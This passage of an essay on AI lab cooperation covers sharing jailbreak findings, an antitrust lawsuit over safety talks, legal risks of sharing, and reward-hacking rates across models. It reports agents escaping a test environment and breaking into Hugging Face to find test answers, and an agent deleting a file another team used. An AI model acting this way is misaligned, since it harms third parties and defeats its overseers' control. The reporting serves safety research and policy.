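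This system works well for jailbreaks, which are short, can be tested by other labs on their own models the same day, and are worth fixing for everyone. It works less well for failed alignment projects. If a team spends a year trying to make a model more honest and gets nowhere, it hasn't found a threat or a dangerous capability, and it may not have found a vulnerability unless some existing model relies on the method. Hearing about the failure could save other labs a year, but none of the three categories clearly covers it.

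Near misses are another gap in what labs share. The Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority about an event that meets a set threshold. It recommends voluntary channels for less serious events and warns that companies will share less if doing so could expose them to penalties. That concern is reasonable, but voluntary sharing lets each company decide whether to tell its rivals about a near miss.

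A serious incident is harder to keep quiet when it harms someone else. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. If they had found the answers on OpenAI's own servers, other labs might never have learned about it.

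### Safety talks and a lawsuit

By September 2026 the largest labs were discussing much closer cooperation. In a September 12 essay, Amodei called for slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could understand the dangers better. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

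Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he saw no need for a waiver and compared the talks to safety cooperation among airlines.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had also discussed creating a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. Its later article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

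A standards body could spread findings faster than papers do, for example by turning a newly discovered failure into a test that every member must run. But it could also make the labs more alike. If its founders write the standards around methods they already use, a lab with a different agenda may have to spend time passing tests that don't fit its approach.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani (2026) writes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,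 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down on its own.

The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan might be illegal. If a court agreed, labs trying to cooperate on safety would have a reason to stop asking publicly what the law allows.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the AI companies' sincerity. The Trump administration called their bid for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The worry is fair because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect them from competitors.

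Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports on the effort to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One position it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognize genuine safety cooperation.

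Guidance from regulators would be a smaller step than an exemption. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the government is revising its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

### Which kinds of sharing are legally risky?

The lawsuit relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn competitors' agreements to fix prices or limit output without much inquiry into their benefits, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most other cooperation. Courts have yet to settle how this applies to AI safety, so the following is only a rough guide.

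| What labs might do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety result independently | Very low | There is no agreement with a competitor |
| Tell each other about a jailbreak or a failed safety method | Low | Each lab can still compete as it likes |
| Test each other's released models | Low | The same |
| Pool chips for joint safety research | Moderate | It could bring benefits, but also reveal each lab's plans |
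| Set a common safety standard | Moderate | The standard could shut out competitors |
| Share prices, release dates or detailed training plans | High | Competitors could use them to coordinate |
| Agree to delay new models | Highest | A court could see it as a limit on output |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that current antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department can review a proposed project and tell companies whether it would be likely to object. Under a separate law on joint research, companies that notify the government of a project can limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. If an illegal agreement cost 10 million subscribers $12 each, the damages would be $120 million instead of $360 million. But this limit is for joint research and probably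 wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down.

The findings alignment researchers most need from one another, such as failed experiments and newly discovered flaws, are therefore among the safest to share. Antitrust law does not explain well why labs keep them private. The wish to stay ahead, embarrassment and the effort of writing up a failure probably matter more. But Felstead is right that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation, and a cautious company lawyer may prefer not to approve sharing.

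Teams in a shared lab face less antitrust risk than separate labs when they exchange training plans or agree to delay a model, because antitrust law generally treats a company and its wholly owned divisions as one firm. Frontier labs couldn't easily get this advantage by merging, since regulators could challenge the merger.

### Has good practice spread?

If every lab learned how to prevent a common bad behavior and applied the lesson equally well, their models should behave similarly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of one such behavior, reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

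Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's report give rates for some of the models.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
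| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, but this may not be because they know something their competitors don't. The gap between Google's best and worst models in the table is about 55 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, two models from different companies. Secrecy between companies can't explain the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Google's teams didn't have to get past a competitor's secrecy to learn from one another.

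Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation, and Google may have put less effort into stopping it from cheating. Even Neon and Hydrogen, from the same generation, differ by more than 10 points. Size, cost and training methods could all matter, so we can't tell from these rates how much of the difference comes from working in different organizations.

The ranking may also depend on the test. In cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, OpenAI's models cheated more often than at least one of Anthropic's, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Those tests used older models and different tasks. The Decoder reports that the institute concluded that training techniques, not only ability, strongly affect how much a model cheats. This suggests that labs with low cheating rates have techniques other labs could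 use.

A better test would follow similar models from several companies before and after one lab published a way to reduce cheating. If cheating rates then fell in the other companies' models, that would be evidence that the finding had spread, especially if those companies reported using the method. Gray Swan's tracker could eventually supply the cheating rates, but only the labs know which methods they used.
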